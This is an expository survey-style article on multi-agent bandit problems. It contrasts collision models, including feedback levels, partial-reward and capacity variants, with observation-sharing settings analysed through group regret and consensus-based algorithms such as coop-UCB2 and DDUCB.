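# Collisions in Multi-Agent Bandits, and How They Differ from Shared Observations

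## Background: learning by trial, alone and in a group

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, called arms. In each round it pulls one arm and collects a random reward. It does not know the arms' average rewards, and it can learn about an arm only by pulling it. In a multi-agent bandit problem, several agents face the same arms at the same time.

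Research on multi-agent bandits considers two settings, both extending the single-agent problem. They differ in what happens when two agents pull the same arm in the same round. In the collision setting, the agents interfere with each other's rewards. In the sharing setting, each agent gets its reward as if it were alone, and researchers study how much agents gain by sharing their observations.

### One agent and its regret

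"One-armed bandit" is American slang for a slot machine (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). A gambler facing a row of these machines must choose which one to play with each coin. The original motivation for the problem was medical. In 1933, Thompson asked how a doctor should choose among several treatments for the next patient, using only evidence from patients already treated. Websites now face the same problem when they choose which advertisement to show the next visitor.

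Suppose there are K arms and T rounds. A pull of arm k yields a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the past, with mean μ_k. Write μ_(1) for the largest mean. The gap of arm k is Δ_k = μ_(1) − μ_k, the expected loss from pulling that arm once instead of the best one. An agent that knew the means would pull the best arm every time and expect a total of T·μ_(1). Regret is the expected shortfall from that total:

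R(T) = T·μ_(1) − E[total reward] = sum over arms k of Δ_k · E[N_k(T)]

Here N_k(T) is the number of times the agent pulls arm k in T rounds. The right-hand side turns a question about money into a question about how often the agent pulls each of the worse arms.

Average reward per round is too coarse a measure for comparing algorithms. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward tends to the best possible value, and this is true of many algorithms. Their total rewards can still differ by arbitrarily large amounts as T grows, and regret measures that difference.

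To keep regret low, the agent has to balance exploration (pulling arms to learn their means) against exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far). Suppose two arms give rewards of either 1 or 0, with means 0.6 and 0.5. A greedy agent pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher sample mean. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial and the worse arm gives 1. The worse arm's sample mean then stays above 0, so the agent never returns to the better arm. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to T. It also grows in proportion to T if the agent always picks arms at random, since on average half its pulls go to the worse arm.

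### The upper confidence bound rule

A standard remedy is to judge each arm by an optimistic estimate, one that leaves room for bad luck. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced the usual version for bounded rewards, the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. In each later round t, give each arm an index: its sample mean plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / N_k), where N_k is the number of pulls the arm has had so far.
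3. Pull the arm with the highest index, record the reward, and go back to step 2.

An arm's bonus shrinks as the agent pulls that arm and grows slowly while the agent pulls others. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds arm A has had 900 pulls and has a sample mean of 0.6, while arm B has had 100 pulls and has a sample mean of 0.5. The bonuses are about 0.12 and 0.37, so the indices are 0.72 and 0.87, and UCB pulls B. If the sample means didn't change, UCB would keep pulling B until it reached about 280 pulls. UCB avoids the greedy agent's trap because it eventually retries an arm that had an unlucky start.

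The proof that this works is short. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that UCB pulls a worse arm k only if at least one of three things is true: the best arm's index has fallen below its true mean, arm k's sample mean exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus, or arm k has had fewer than 8 ln T / Δ_k² pulls. The first two are rare statistical accidents, and their probabilities shrink so fast with t that they add only a constant number of pulls however long the game lasts. That leaves roughly 8 ln T / Δ_k² pulls of arm k, each costing Δ_k, so the regret is at most

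sum over worse arms of (8 ln T / Δ_k), plus a constant.

The regret bound has the gap in its denominator, so it grows as the gap shrinks. Pulling an arm that is only slightly worse loses little reward each time, but the agent needs so many more pulls to rule it out that the total loss is larger.

### How low regret can go

Logarithmic growth is also the best that any sensible algorithm can achieve. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985. For arms that pay 1 or 0, and for large T, regret is at least about

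(sum over worse arms of Δ_k / kl(μ_k, μ_(1))) × ln T.

Strictly, the theorem applies only in the limit as T grows, where R(T) / ln T cannot settle below the sum in brackets. It covers every "uniformly good" algorithm, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the arms' means are. Some such condition is necessary because an algorithm that always pulls arm 2 has zero regret when arm 2 is best, even though it learns nothing.

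The quantity kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins with success probabilities p and q:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence kl(p, q) measures how much evidence one flip gives, on average, against the hypothesis that the coin has probability q when it really has probability p. The smaller the divergence, the more flips it takes to tell the two apart. It depends on the means themselves as well as the gap between them. For means of 0.5 and 0.6, kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.020. For 0.89 and 0.99 the gap is the same, but kl(0.89, 0.99) is about 0.169, because even a few failures are strong evidence against a success probability of 0.99. The agent needs about 49 ln T pulls of the worse arm in the first case and about 6 ln T in the second.

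The first of the two arguments is the mean of the arm that generates the data. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) reverses the arguments in its statement of the theorem, which would roughly double the bound for means of 0.89 and 0.99.

The logarithm comes from the need to rule out that the worse arm is actually the better one. Suppose there are two arms and arm 2 is worse, and imagine a rival world that differs only in that arm 2's mean is just above arm 1's. The agent can tell the two worlds apart only by pulling arm 2. In the rival world, a uniformly good algorithm must pull arm 2 almost all the time, so the probability that it pulls arm 2 only a handful of times is about 1/T or less. After n pulls of arm 2, a typical record of rewards is only about e^(n·kl) times as likely in the real world as in the rival one. If n·kl stays below ln T, multiplying a probability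 of 1/T by that factor still leaves it small. The algorithm will therefore rarely pull arm 2 fewer than ln T / kl times in the real world.

For means of 0.5 and 0.6, the lower bound is about 4.9 ln T, while the UCB guarantee above is 80 ln T. Most of that difference comes from a loose proof and a bonus that is larger than necessary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe refinements that reduce the constant to nearly 1/(2Δ), which is 5 here. They also describe KL-UCB, a variant that computes its confidence bounds from kl and attains the Lai–Robbins constant for arms of this kind.

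These results apply when T is large, and it may have to be very large. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove that regret at first grows almost linearly, while the agent has too few observations to separate the arms. Regret then goes through a transition before reaching the logarithmic phase, which many applications never reach. They simulate six arms with means between 0.005 and 0.05 under Thompson sampling, a rule that draws a plausible mean for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The regret stays below the Lai–Robbins lower bound unless T is extremely large. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the limit as T grows, but it means the formula is not a reliable forecast for a short experiment.

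The Lai–Robbins bound holds the means fixed while T grows. A worst-case bound instead fixes T and lets an opponent choose the means to suit it. The logarithmic bound is uninformative when the gaps are very small, because it grows without limit as they shrink towards zero, while the true loss on arm k cannot exceed Δ_k·T. The worst case has gaps of intermediate size. Suppose one arm has mean 1/2 + ε and the rest have mean 1/2. An agent needs around 1/ε² pulls per arm to find the good one, or K/ε² in all. If ε is about √(K/T), that search takes about all T rounds, and the agent loses about ε in most of them, for a total of order √(KT).

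For every algorithm and every T ≥ K, there is a set of means on which regret is at least √(KT)/20. UCB comes within a factor of about √(ln T) of this rate, and MOSS attains it up to a constant. When T goes from ten thousand to a million, ln T grows by half and √T grows tenfold. Results for several agents come in both forms, logarithmic for fixed means and square-root for the worst case, and comparing bounds of different forms is meaningless.

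### Several agents on the same arms

In the multi-agent version, M agents play the same K arms in the same rounds. The collision setting came from radio engineering. Governments license much of the radio spectrum to "primary" users, who leave many of their channels idle much of the time. A "secondary" device may transmit on one of these channels while the primary user is silent. It does not know in advance which channels are most often free, and it can sense only one at a time, so it faces a bandit problem in which the channels are the arms.

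Boursier and Perchet trace the earliest models, which had a single device, to 2008–2010. They also describe a field test by Moy and Besson, who ran UCB on a device in a working network for small connected objects in Rennes, France. The device chose among three channels. After only 129 transmissions, it did twice as well as devices that picked channels at random.

Having several learning devices adds a difficulty, because they all end up choosing the same channels. *Distributed Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit with Multiple Players* (Liu and Zhao, 2009) formulated the problem for M agents that exchange no information. Besides radio, its intended applications included agents that collect ore from several sites and companies that compete for advertising space on websites. *Distributed Algorithms for Learning and Cognitive Medium Access with Logarithmic Regret* (Anandkumar, Michael and colleagues,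 2010) studied secondary radio users. If two of them transmit on the same free channel, both transmissions fail, so regret comes from collisions as well as from ignorance of the channels. The two groups independently proved that regret can still grow only logarithmically.

*Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2005) studies the sharing setting in a community of users who choose among products or resources whose quality may change over time. Some users are dishonest and may mislead the rest. The honest users are divided into coalitions, and members of a coalition see the same expected quality if they try the same resource at the same time. By learning from each other's experience, honest users can reduce their average regret to an arbitrarily small constant in a polylogarithmic number of steps (a power of a logarithm). Earlier methods needed a number of steps proportional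 to the size of the problem, according to a notice for a talk by Awerbuch on this work (Princeton University, 2005). Later authors usually cite the journal version, Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2008).

Later work mostly left out dishonest users and focused on the network. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) studies agents connected by a communication graph, who receive information about each other's past choices after a delay. This communication reduces the average regret per agent below the √(KT) that an isolated agent faces in the worst case.

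Bar-On and Mansour (2019), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, state the assumption that makes this possible, which is that the loss depends on the action and the time step, but not on which agent acts or how many agents choose the same action. They treat agents that compete for radio channels as a separate research area. They credit its first regret bounds to a 2014 paper by Avner and Mannor, but Liu and Zhao had proved such bounds about five years earlier.

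The names of the two areas are no help in telling them apart. Boursier and Perchet use "multiplayer" for problems with collisions and list "multi-agent", "cooperative" and "distributed" as names for problems without them. Plenty of papers do otherwise:

- *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (2025) has two of the sharing words in its title, and collisions as well.
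- Bubeck, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, call their problem "(cooperative) multi-player", and in it agents that choose the same action suffer the maximal loss.
- Branzei and Peres (2021), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, write about "multiplayer" learning in which nobody collides.

The only safe course is to find the line in a paper that defines the reward. Let X_k(t) be the reward that arm k offers in round t. The two basic rules for an agent that pulls arm k are:

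- **Collision setting:** the agent receives X_k(t) if no other agent pulled arm k in that round, and 0 otherwise. (Some models let colliding agents keep part of the reward.)
- **Sharing setting:** the agent receives a reward with mean μ_k, whatever the other agents did.

### A running example

The example used throughout to compare the two settings has two agents and three arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the mean rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The agents do not know these means.

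If both agents pull the 0.9 arm in the same round, each receives 0 in the collision setting, even if the arm would have given a reward of 1. In the sharing setting, each agent's expected reward is 0.9. If one agent pulls the 0.9 arm and the other pulls the 0.8 arm, their expected rewards are 0.9 and 0.8 in both settings.

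## What counts as a collision, and what agents see of it

The standard model of the collision setting expresses its payoff rule with a collision indicator, η_k(t), which is 1 if at least two agents pull arm k in round t, and 0 otherwise. If agent m pulls arm k, which offers the reward X_k(t), it receives

r_m(t) = X_k(t) × (1 − η_k(t)).

The collision indicator has the same value whether two agents or five choose the same arm. Papers that count collisions often count each agent involved. For example, *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2017) counts three agents on one arm as three collisions.

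Under this rule, when there are no more agents than arms, the best allocation is a matching (at most one agent per arm) that covers the M best arms. Its expected reward per round is μ_(1) + … + μ_(M), which is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 in the running example.

The indicator depends only on which agents pulled which arms. A lone agent on the 0.9 arm gets a zero in one round out of ten, but this is not a collision. If both agents pull the arm in a round when its reward would have been zero anyway, they do collide, although they lose no reward.

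Pulling the same arm also isn't enough for interference. Suppose two agents each draw an independent reward from the 0.9 arm and keep all of it. Their expected total is 1.8 and neither reduces the other's reward, so this is the sharing setting. It is also the sharing setting if the arm makes a single draw and both agents receive the full amount. The expected total is still 1.8, but the agents learn less, because n rounds together on the arm give them n different observations instead of 2n.

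### Four levels of feedback

The payoff rule does not specify what an agent learns after its pull. Boursier and Perchet list four possibilities. The third column below assumes rewards of 1 or 0.

| Level | What the agent sees | What it may not know | Radio example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sensing | η_k(t) and X_k(t) | Nothing about its own arm | A device checks the channel for a licensed user and also detects other learning devices on it |
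| Statistic sensing | X_k(t) and its reward | Whether it collided, if X_k(t) was 0 | A device listens for a licensed user, transmits if the channel is free, and learns whether the message got through |
| Collision sensing | η_k(t) and its reward | What the arm offered, if it collided | A device cannot check for a licensed user but detects whether another learning device shared its channel |
| No sensing | Its reward only | Why it got a zero | A small connected object sends a message and gets either an acknowledgement or silence |

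Boursier and Perchet link statistic sensing to spectrum access and no sensing to networks of connected objects. The examples for full sensing and collision sensing illustrate what a device would need in those settings. In *Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with Collision-Dependent Reward Distributions*, Shi and Shen (2021) say that collisions are difficult to detect in practice and regard no sensing as the more realistic assumption.

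No sensing is the hardest level. Agents at the other three levels can ignore their extra feedback, so any strategy that works without sensing also works for them, but a strategy that works at those levels may not work without sensing. With 0/1 rewards, a reward of 1 proves that the agent was alone, as both *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) and *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021) point out. A reward of 0 can come from a draw of 0 without a collision, a collision that destroyed a reward of 1, or a collision on an arm that offered 0 anyway.

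A zero is stronger evidence of a collision on an arm that rarely gives a zero without one. Suppose the other agent in the running example picks one of the three arms at random. The probability of a collision is then about 83% after a zero on the 0.9 arm, but only about 42% after a zero on the 0.3 arm.

Pulling the same arm repeatedly helps an agent detect a collision if the other agent stays on that arm. On the 0.9 arm, a lone agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing four zeros in a row. On the 0.3 arm, it takes 26 zeros to get below that probability. In general, detecting a persistent collision with high probability takes on the order of ln T / μ rounds without collision sensing, and one round with it. The agent doesn't know μ, so it doesn't know how many zeros in a row indicate a collision. Many algorithms for no sensing, including some that send messages through collisions, therefore require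 a known lower bound on the means.

Unrecognised collisions also distort what an agent learns about the arms. If the other agent pulls the 0.9 arm in 80% of rounds, an agent that pulls it independently earns an average of 0.18 per pull. An agent that doesn't account for collisions would therefore rank the best arm below the 0.3 arm. An agent with collision sensing can discard the rounds with collisions and estimate the mean from the rest.

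These difficulties do not necessarily make regret grow faster. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) proved that agents with no sensing can keep regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when an adversary fixes all the rewards in advance. Bubeck and colleagues had conjectured that T^(2/3) was unavoidable.

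The ambiguity disappears if no arm ever gives a reward of exactly zero. A zero then always means a collision, and no sensing becomes equivalent to collision sensing, as Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2020) note in *Decentralized Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with No Collision Information*. The condition has to hold for each arm separately. Their formula can be read as requiring only that the arms never all give zero at once, which would be too weak. If even one arm sometimes gives zero, agents that get a zero from it can't tell whether they collided.

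Whether the condition holds depends partly on what the reward measures. Agents can detect collisions from the reward alone if it is a data rate that varies continuously and is never exactly zero without a collision, but not if it records only whether a message arrived. Besson and Kaufmann give this as a reason to study 0/1 rewards, which they call the hardest case.

The distinction between one common draw and two separate draws for colliding agents matters only at some levels of feedback. It makes no difference under collision sensing or no sensing, because at most one agent per round sees what an arm offered. With full or statistic sensing, colliding agents do see the draws. If two agents have identical histories and follow the same deterministic rule, a common draw keeps their histories identical, so they pick the same arm every round. Separate draws can make their histories differ and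 so end the deadlock.

### Collisions that destroy only part of the reward

The zero-reward rule is a reasonable model of collisions in some radio protocols, including the collision-avoidance scheme in WiFi. But many modern devices can share a channel at a reduced data rate, and for them the rule overstates the loss.

Tekin and Liu (2012), in *Online Learning in Decentralized Multiuser Resource Sharing Problems*, let the reward depend on how many agents use the arm. Write μ_(k,n) for the mean reward per agent when n agents are on arm k. The best allocation is now a head count for each arm. It chooses n_1, …, n_K, adding up to M, to maximise

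sum over arms k of n_k · μ_(k,n_k).

The best allocation may put several agents on one arm and leave another empty. Suppose the running example has a third agent, and that two agents on the same arm each earn 70% of its usual mean, while three earn nothing. One agent per arm earns a total of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.0. Two agents on the 0.9 arm and one on the 0.8 arm earn 2 × 0.63 + 0.8 = 2.06, so the group does better by leaving the 0.3 arm empty.

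The agents have more to learn in this model because they face up to K·M unknown means instead of K. Tekin and Liu give each agent a fixed exploration sequence so that everyone samples each arm with every possible number of agents on it. With two agents and two arms, one agent can pull arms 1, 1, 2, 2 while the other pulls 1, 2, 1, 2. After four rounds, each has tried each arm once alone and once with the other agent. The agents can use these samples because they see how many others are on their arm, which is more information than the collision indicator would give them.

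Tekin and Liu prove logarithmic regret for this model if the best head count is unique and the agents know a lower bound on the gap between it and the second best. They describe finding the best head count as NP-hard, which seems too pessimistic when all agents have the same means. In that case, a dynamic program that adds one arm at a time and records the best total for each number of agents placed so far needs about K·M² steps.

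Sharing an arm's reward does not always change the best allocation. Boursier and Perchet describe work by Boyarski and colleagues in which n agents on an arm each get 1/n of its usual mean. If the means are common to all agents, an occupied arm yields μ_k in total however many agents are on it. Putting more agents on the same arm adds no reward, so the best allocation is again one agent on each of the M best arms.

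*Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Zero Rewards on Collisions* (Magesh and Veeravalli, 2019) lets each agent see only its own reward, not the number of agents on its arm. Up to N agents can earn a reward on the same arm, but if more than N choose it, they all get zero. With K arms, the system can therefore hold up to N·K agents, compared with K in the standard model.

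An agent that sees a middling reward can't tell whether the draw was unlucky or many other agents chose the same arm. Magesh and Veeravalli solve this by having each agent use its rank, a number no other agent holds, to explore in groups of prearranged size. Each agent then knows how many are on its arm without observing it. Bande and Veeravalli had earlier tried to infer this number from the rewards, which works only if each extra agent lowers the mean reward by a lot compared with the noise. Boursier and Perchet consider that a very strong assumption.

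Magesh and Veeravalli's regret bound is of order (ln T)^(1+δ) for a chosen δ between 0 and 1, slightly worse than logarithmic. In their model, the same arm may also be worth different amounts to different agents, so the best allocation depends on which agents play each arm as well as how many. They call any assignment of agents to arms a "matching", even when several agents share an arm.

Shi and Shen's model has two reward distributions per arm. A lone agent on arm k draws from one with mean μ_k, and colliding agents draw from another with mean ν_k, however many there are. Shi and Shen assume that the largest ν is below the smallest μ, so the best allocation is still one agent on each of the M best arms. If two agents share an arm and there are no more agents than arms, some other arm is empty. Moving one of the two agents to the empty arm raises its expected reward without lowering the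 other's.

The assumption is strict when one arm has a low mean. In the running example, it requires every collision mean to be below 0.3. Without it, the conclusion can be false. If two agents on the 0.9 arm each still had a mean reward of 0.88, they would earn 1.76 together, more than the 1.7 they would earn by splitting up.

In the no-sensing setting, collisions are harder to detect when they reduce rewards without always making them zero. If a collision always gives a reward of zero, an agent that receives a 1 knows it didn't collide, although a zero could come from either a collision or a bad draw. But if a collision lowers an arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 from 0.9 to 0.2, a 1 can also come from a collision, so no single observation shows whether one occurred.

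Shi and Shen also give the general condition under which the no-sensing setting is as good as collision sensing. On every arm, the rewards possible with a collision must not overlap with those possible without one. The rule about rewards that are never zero is the special case in which a collision always gives a reward of zero.

### Arms with room for several agents

An arm may also have a fixed capacity C_k. If two agents can use the arm without any loss but three cannot, the standard indicator is wrong, because it registers a collision as soon as a second agent arrives. Instead, η_k(t) should equal 1 only when the number of agents on the arm exceeds C_k. This rule doesn't determine what happens to the agents on an overloaded arm, which differs between two models.

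*Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Finite Shareable Resources Arms* (Wang, Xie and Lui, 2022) gives each arm k a capacity C_k. When a agents choose the arm, a single reward X_k is drawn, and the group receives min(a, C_k) · X_k. Agents beyond the capacity add nothing to this total, but they don't reduce it. Two agents on an arm with capacity one therefore still receive X_k between them, whereas in the standard model they would receive nothing.

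*Meet Me at the Arm* (Hu and Pacchiano, 2025) uses a harsher rule. Up to C_k agents on arm k each get an independent draw with mean μ_k, but if one more joins, every agent on the arm gets zero.

In both models, the best allocation fills the best arm to capacity, then the next best, and so on until every agent has a place. With three agents and a capacity of two on every arm of the running example, two agents go to the 0.9 arm and one to the 0.8 arm, for a total of 2.6 per round. If all three choose the 0.9 arm, together they earn 1.8 under Wang, Xie and Lui's rule and nothing under Hu and Pacchiano's.

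The agents don't know the arms' mean rewards or capacities. Wang and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for two kinds of feedback. In one, an agent sees the number of agents on its arm. In the other, it sees a single bit indicating whether it shares the arm, which doesn't show whether the arm is over capacity.

Hu and Pacchiano's agents cannot sense collisions directly. To find an arm's capacity, they pull it in groups of different sizes. One positive reward proves that a group of that size fits, while a long run of zeros from an arm known to give high rewards indicates an overload. To coordinate, some agents overload an arm on purpose, and the others notice the unexpected run of zeros.

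Let V be the number of arms that the best allocation uses, and number the arms from best to worst. Hu and Pacchiano's algorithm, A-CAPELLA, has regret of order

K² · M · max(M, K − V) · ln(TMK) / Δ,

where Δ is the smaller of two gaps: the one between arms V and V + 1, and the one between arms V − 1 and V. The gap between V and V + 1 separates the arms worth using from the rest, as in the standard model. The other gap matters because arm V may be only partly full. With three agents and capacities of two, the group has to know which of the 0.9 and 0.8 arms deserves the second agent, so Δ is 0.1. Two agents with capacities of one would use both arms fully, and their order would be irrelevant.

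The result assumes that the agents know M, T and their own ranks, and follow a protocol agreed in advance. Hu and Pacchiano prove no lower bound, so it is unclear how much of the factor K²M is necessary. According to them, Wang and colleagues' bounds grow as 1/μ², where μ is the mean of the worst arm. A-CAPELLA's bound avoids this dependence, but the two models differ in both payoffs and feedback, so the bounds are for different problems.

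Hu and Pacchiano simulated four agents and five arms, each arm with a capacity of two, with a Δ of 0.5, and averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared A-CAPELLA with Selfish UCB, in which each agent runs UCB as if it were alone, and with EXP3, a single-agent algorithm for adversarial rewards. A-CAPELLA's average regret was clearly lower than Selfish UCB's only after about 400,000 rounds, and lower than EXP3's only after about 600,000. These results support the logarithmic growth, but they come from one configuration with a large gap.

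### Collisions between nearby points

When the options form a continuum, such as positions for a drone, agents sampling at random would almost never choose exactly the same point. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts choices that are too close as collisions. It assumes that the mean reward changes gradually from point to point, and studies two definitions of "too close".

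The simpler one divides the space into cells of equal size, fixed in advance. Agents in the same cell collide and receive zero reward, along with a special symbol that marks the collision, which amounts to collision sensing. The best allocation takes the M cells with the highest peaks and puts one agent at the peak of each. A cell's centre can be a poor guide to its value, because the peak may lie near the edge.

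When a collision means being in the same cell, two agents on either side of a border don't collide, however close they are. If the interval from 0 to 1 is cut in half, agents at 0.49 and 0.51 don't collide, while agents at 0.01 and 0.49 do. This rule is reasonable for radio channels or delivery zones, where the borders are real, but not for robots that get in each other's way.

For such cases, Chakraborty and colleagues let agents collide whenever they are within a distance ρ of each other. There are no fixed arms to occupy, and an agent can collide with two others that don't collide with each other. To recover something like arms, Chakraborty and colleagues choose centres at least r apart, with r greater than ρ, and draw a "safe ball" of radius less than (r − ρ)/2 around each. Points in different balls are always more than ρ apart, so each ball can serve as a cell.

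This also changes the benchmark, because regret now compares the agents with the best assignment to the chosen balls, which may be worse than the best placement that avoids collisions. For example, if ρ = 0.1 and a reward function on a line has peaks at 0.50 and 0.62, two agents could sit on the peaks without colliding. But if the centres are 0.2 apart, at 0.5, 0.7 and so on, each ball has a radius below 0.05, so the peak at 0.62 lies outside all of them. An algorithm could then have almost no regret by this measure without ever using the second peak.

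## Agents that share observations and do not interfere

In the sharing setting, all the agents can pull the best arm at once without reducing each other's rewards, so they affect each other only through the data they share.

Group regret compares the agents with a group that always pulls the best arm:

R(T) = M·T·μ_(1) − E[total reward of all agents] = sum over arms k of Δ_k · E[N_k(T)]

This is the one-agent formula, except that N_k(T) counts the pulls of arm k by all M agents. Individual regret counts only one agent's pulls. Group regret is the same whether the agents divide the bad pulls equally or one agent makes them all.

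### What pooling is worth

M agents that never communicate have a total regret of M times the one-agent regret. If they pool their observations, ruling out a worse arm takes as much evidence as before, but the group has to collect it only once. Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2020), in *Distributed Cooperative Decision Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits*, state the corresponding lower bound. Even if a central computer sees every observation, the group must pull a worse arm k about ln T / kl(μ_k, μ_(1)) times in total, the same number as a single agent.

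In the running example, the lower bound for one agent is about 2.8 ln T. Two isolated agents therefore lose at least 5.7 ln T between them, while two agents that pool their observations perfectly can lose as little as 2.8 ln T, or 1.4 ln T each. With 100 agents, the total is at least 283 ln T if they are isolated, but can still be as low as 2.8 ln T if they pool perfectly.

Some regret remains however well the agents communicate, because all M agents must pull an arm in the first round, before any of them has observed a reward. Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits*, give this initial regret as (M/K + 1) times the sum of the gaps, up to a constant.

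Pooling also reduces regret by less in the worst case, where an opponent chooses the arms' mean rewards. Isolated agents then have total regret on the order of M√(KT). *QuACK* (Howson, Filippi and Pike-Burke, 2024) gives a lower bound of √(MT(K − 1))/27 for agents that communicate instantly, so pooling can reduce regret by a factor of about √M rather than M. A group with more data can detect smaller gaps between the means, but the opponent responds by making the gaps smaller.

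All this assumes that agents on the same arm get separate draws, because a common draw gives the group only one new observation.

### Averaging with neighbours

In many applications an agent can exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. Landgren and colleagues let information spread by *running consensus*, a form of gossip (repeated averaging between neighbours). For each arm, every agent keeps two numbers: an estimate of how often the group has pulled the arm, divided by M, and an estimate of the total reward from it, also divided by M. A round goes as follows:

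1. The agent pulls an arm, adds 1 to its count for that arm, and adds the reward to its reward total.
2. It sends its numbers for all arms to its neighbours.
3. It replaces each number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers.
4. It divides reward by count to estimate each arm's mean.

For a single arm, write n̂ for the list of all agents' counts and ŝ for the list of their reward totals. Let ξ(t) record who pulled the arm in round t, and r(t) what they received from it. Then

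n̂(t) = P(n̂(t−1) + ξ(t)) and ŝ(t) = P(ŝ(t−1) + r(t)).

The matrix P holds the averaging weights. An agent gives each neighbour the weight κ/d_max and gives itself the remaining weight. Here d_max is the largest number of neighbours any agent has, and κ is a step size of at most 1.

Take three agents in a line, A–B–C, with κ = 2/3. Each neighbour gets a weight of 1/3, so the rows of P are (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). In round 1, A and C pull the same arm. A receives 1 and C receives 0, while B pulls something else. Nobody touches the arm again for a while. The pooled mean is 0.5, and the agents approach it like this:

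| After round | Counts (A, B, C) | Reward totals (A, B, C) | Estimated means (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 0.83, 0.5, 0.17 |
| 3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 13/27, 9/27, 5/27 | 0.72, 0.5, 0.28 |

The reward totals always add up to 1, so averaging neither loses a reward nor counts it twice. Multiplying a count by M gives the true number of pulls, 2. A's error falls to 2/3 of its previous value every round, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 2/9.

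Landgren and colleagues' algorithm, coop-UCB2, uses these estimates in the UCB rule. It widens the bonus a little to allow for observations that have not spread yet. An agent needs to know M but nothing about the shape of the network.

### Why a sparse network costs a fixed amount

The factor 2/3 in the example is |λ_2|, the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of P. The difference 1 − |λ_2| is the *spectral gap*. It is large when information mixes quickly and close to zero in long, thin networks.

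Each pull creates a disagreement between the agents, which then decays geometrically. Even if agents go on pulling forever, the disagreements left over from all past rounds add up to at most a geometric series, and 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … is only 2. Landgren and colleagues prove that an agent's count never strays from the true count per agent by more than

ε_n = √M · (sum over p ≥ 2 of |λ_p| / (1 − |λ_p|)),

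which is about 3.5 for the three agents in a line. The number of pulls needed to rule out an arm grows with ln T, so a fixed error matters less and less. In their regret bound, the term in ln T approaches a limit that does not depend on the network, and the network's shape affects a separate term that does not depend on T.

That separate term can be enormous, though. For each agent, it includes the round at which a slowly growing function f(t) overtakes an index of how badly placed the agent is. Landgren and colleagues use f(t) = √(ln t) in their simulations, so an index of 3 contributes e^9, or about 8,100 rounds, and an index of 5 contributes 72 billion. The simulated regret is far lower, so the bound is of little use for predicting the regret on a particular network.

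Martínez-Rubio and colleagues obtain a much smaller network term with DDUCB. Only the newest observations are badly mixed, so agents can leave them out temporarily. DDUCB divides time into stages of C rounds. During each stage, agents choose arms using only data that is already well mixed, average the data from the previous stage, and store new rewards for the next one. Their information is at most 2C − 1 rounds out of date, and a delay of d rounds adds at most d times the sum of the gaps to the regret of UCB.

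DDUCB also speeds up the averaging. Agents combine their two latest averages, with weights taken from Chebyshev polynomials, so that the estimates move further in the direction they were already moving. The time needed then grows as one over the square root of the spectral gap, instead of one over the gap. For 100 agents in a circle, each giving equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, ordinary averaging takes about 5,850 rounds to reach the accuracy DDUCB requires, and accelerated averaging takes 164. No method could take fewer than 50, because agents on opposite sides of the circle are 50 steps apart.

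The group regret of DDUCB is at most about

sum over worse arms of (35σ² ln(MT) / Δ_k) + (M(6C + 1) + 4) · (sum of the gaps),

where σ² measures the noise and is at most 1/4 for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose those 100 agents face the three arms of the running example for a million rounds. The bound comes to about 710 per agent, of which 690 is the network term. For an isolated agent, the UCB guarantee is about 1,290. After only a thousand rounds the isolated agent's guarantee is about 645, so the theory promises no benefit from cooperation over so short a period. These are upper bounds, and actual losses should be lower.

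Martínez-Rubio and colleagues also simulated circles and square grids of 100 to 225 agents. DDUCB's regret was almost flat after a few stages, while the regret of coop-UCB, an earlier algorithm by Landgren's group, was still climbing after 10,000 rounds, even with its exploration parameter tuned. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues also found a mistake in the proof by Landgren's group, which used a probability inequality that doesn't hold when the number of pulls depends on past rewards. In a 2020 paper, Landgren and colleagues proved a suitable inequality and pointed out that DDUCB has the drawback of requiring agents to know a bound on the spectral gap.

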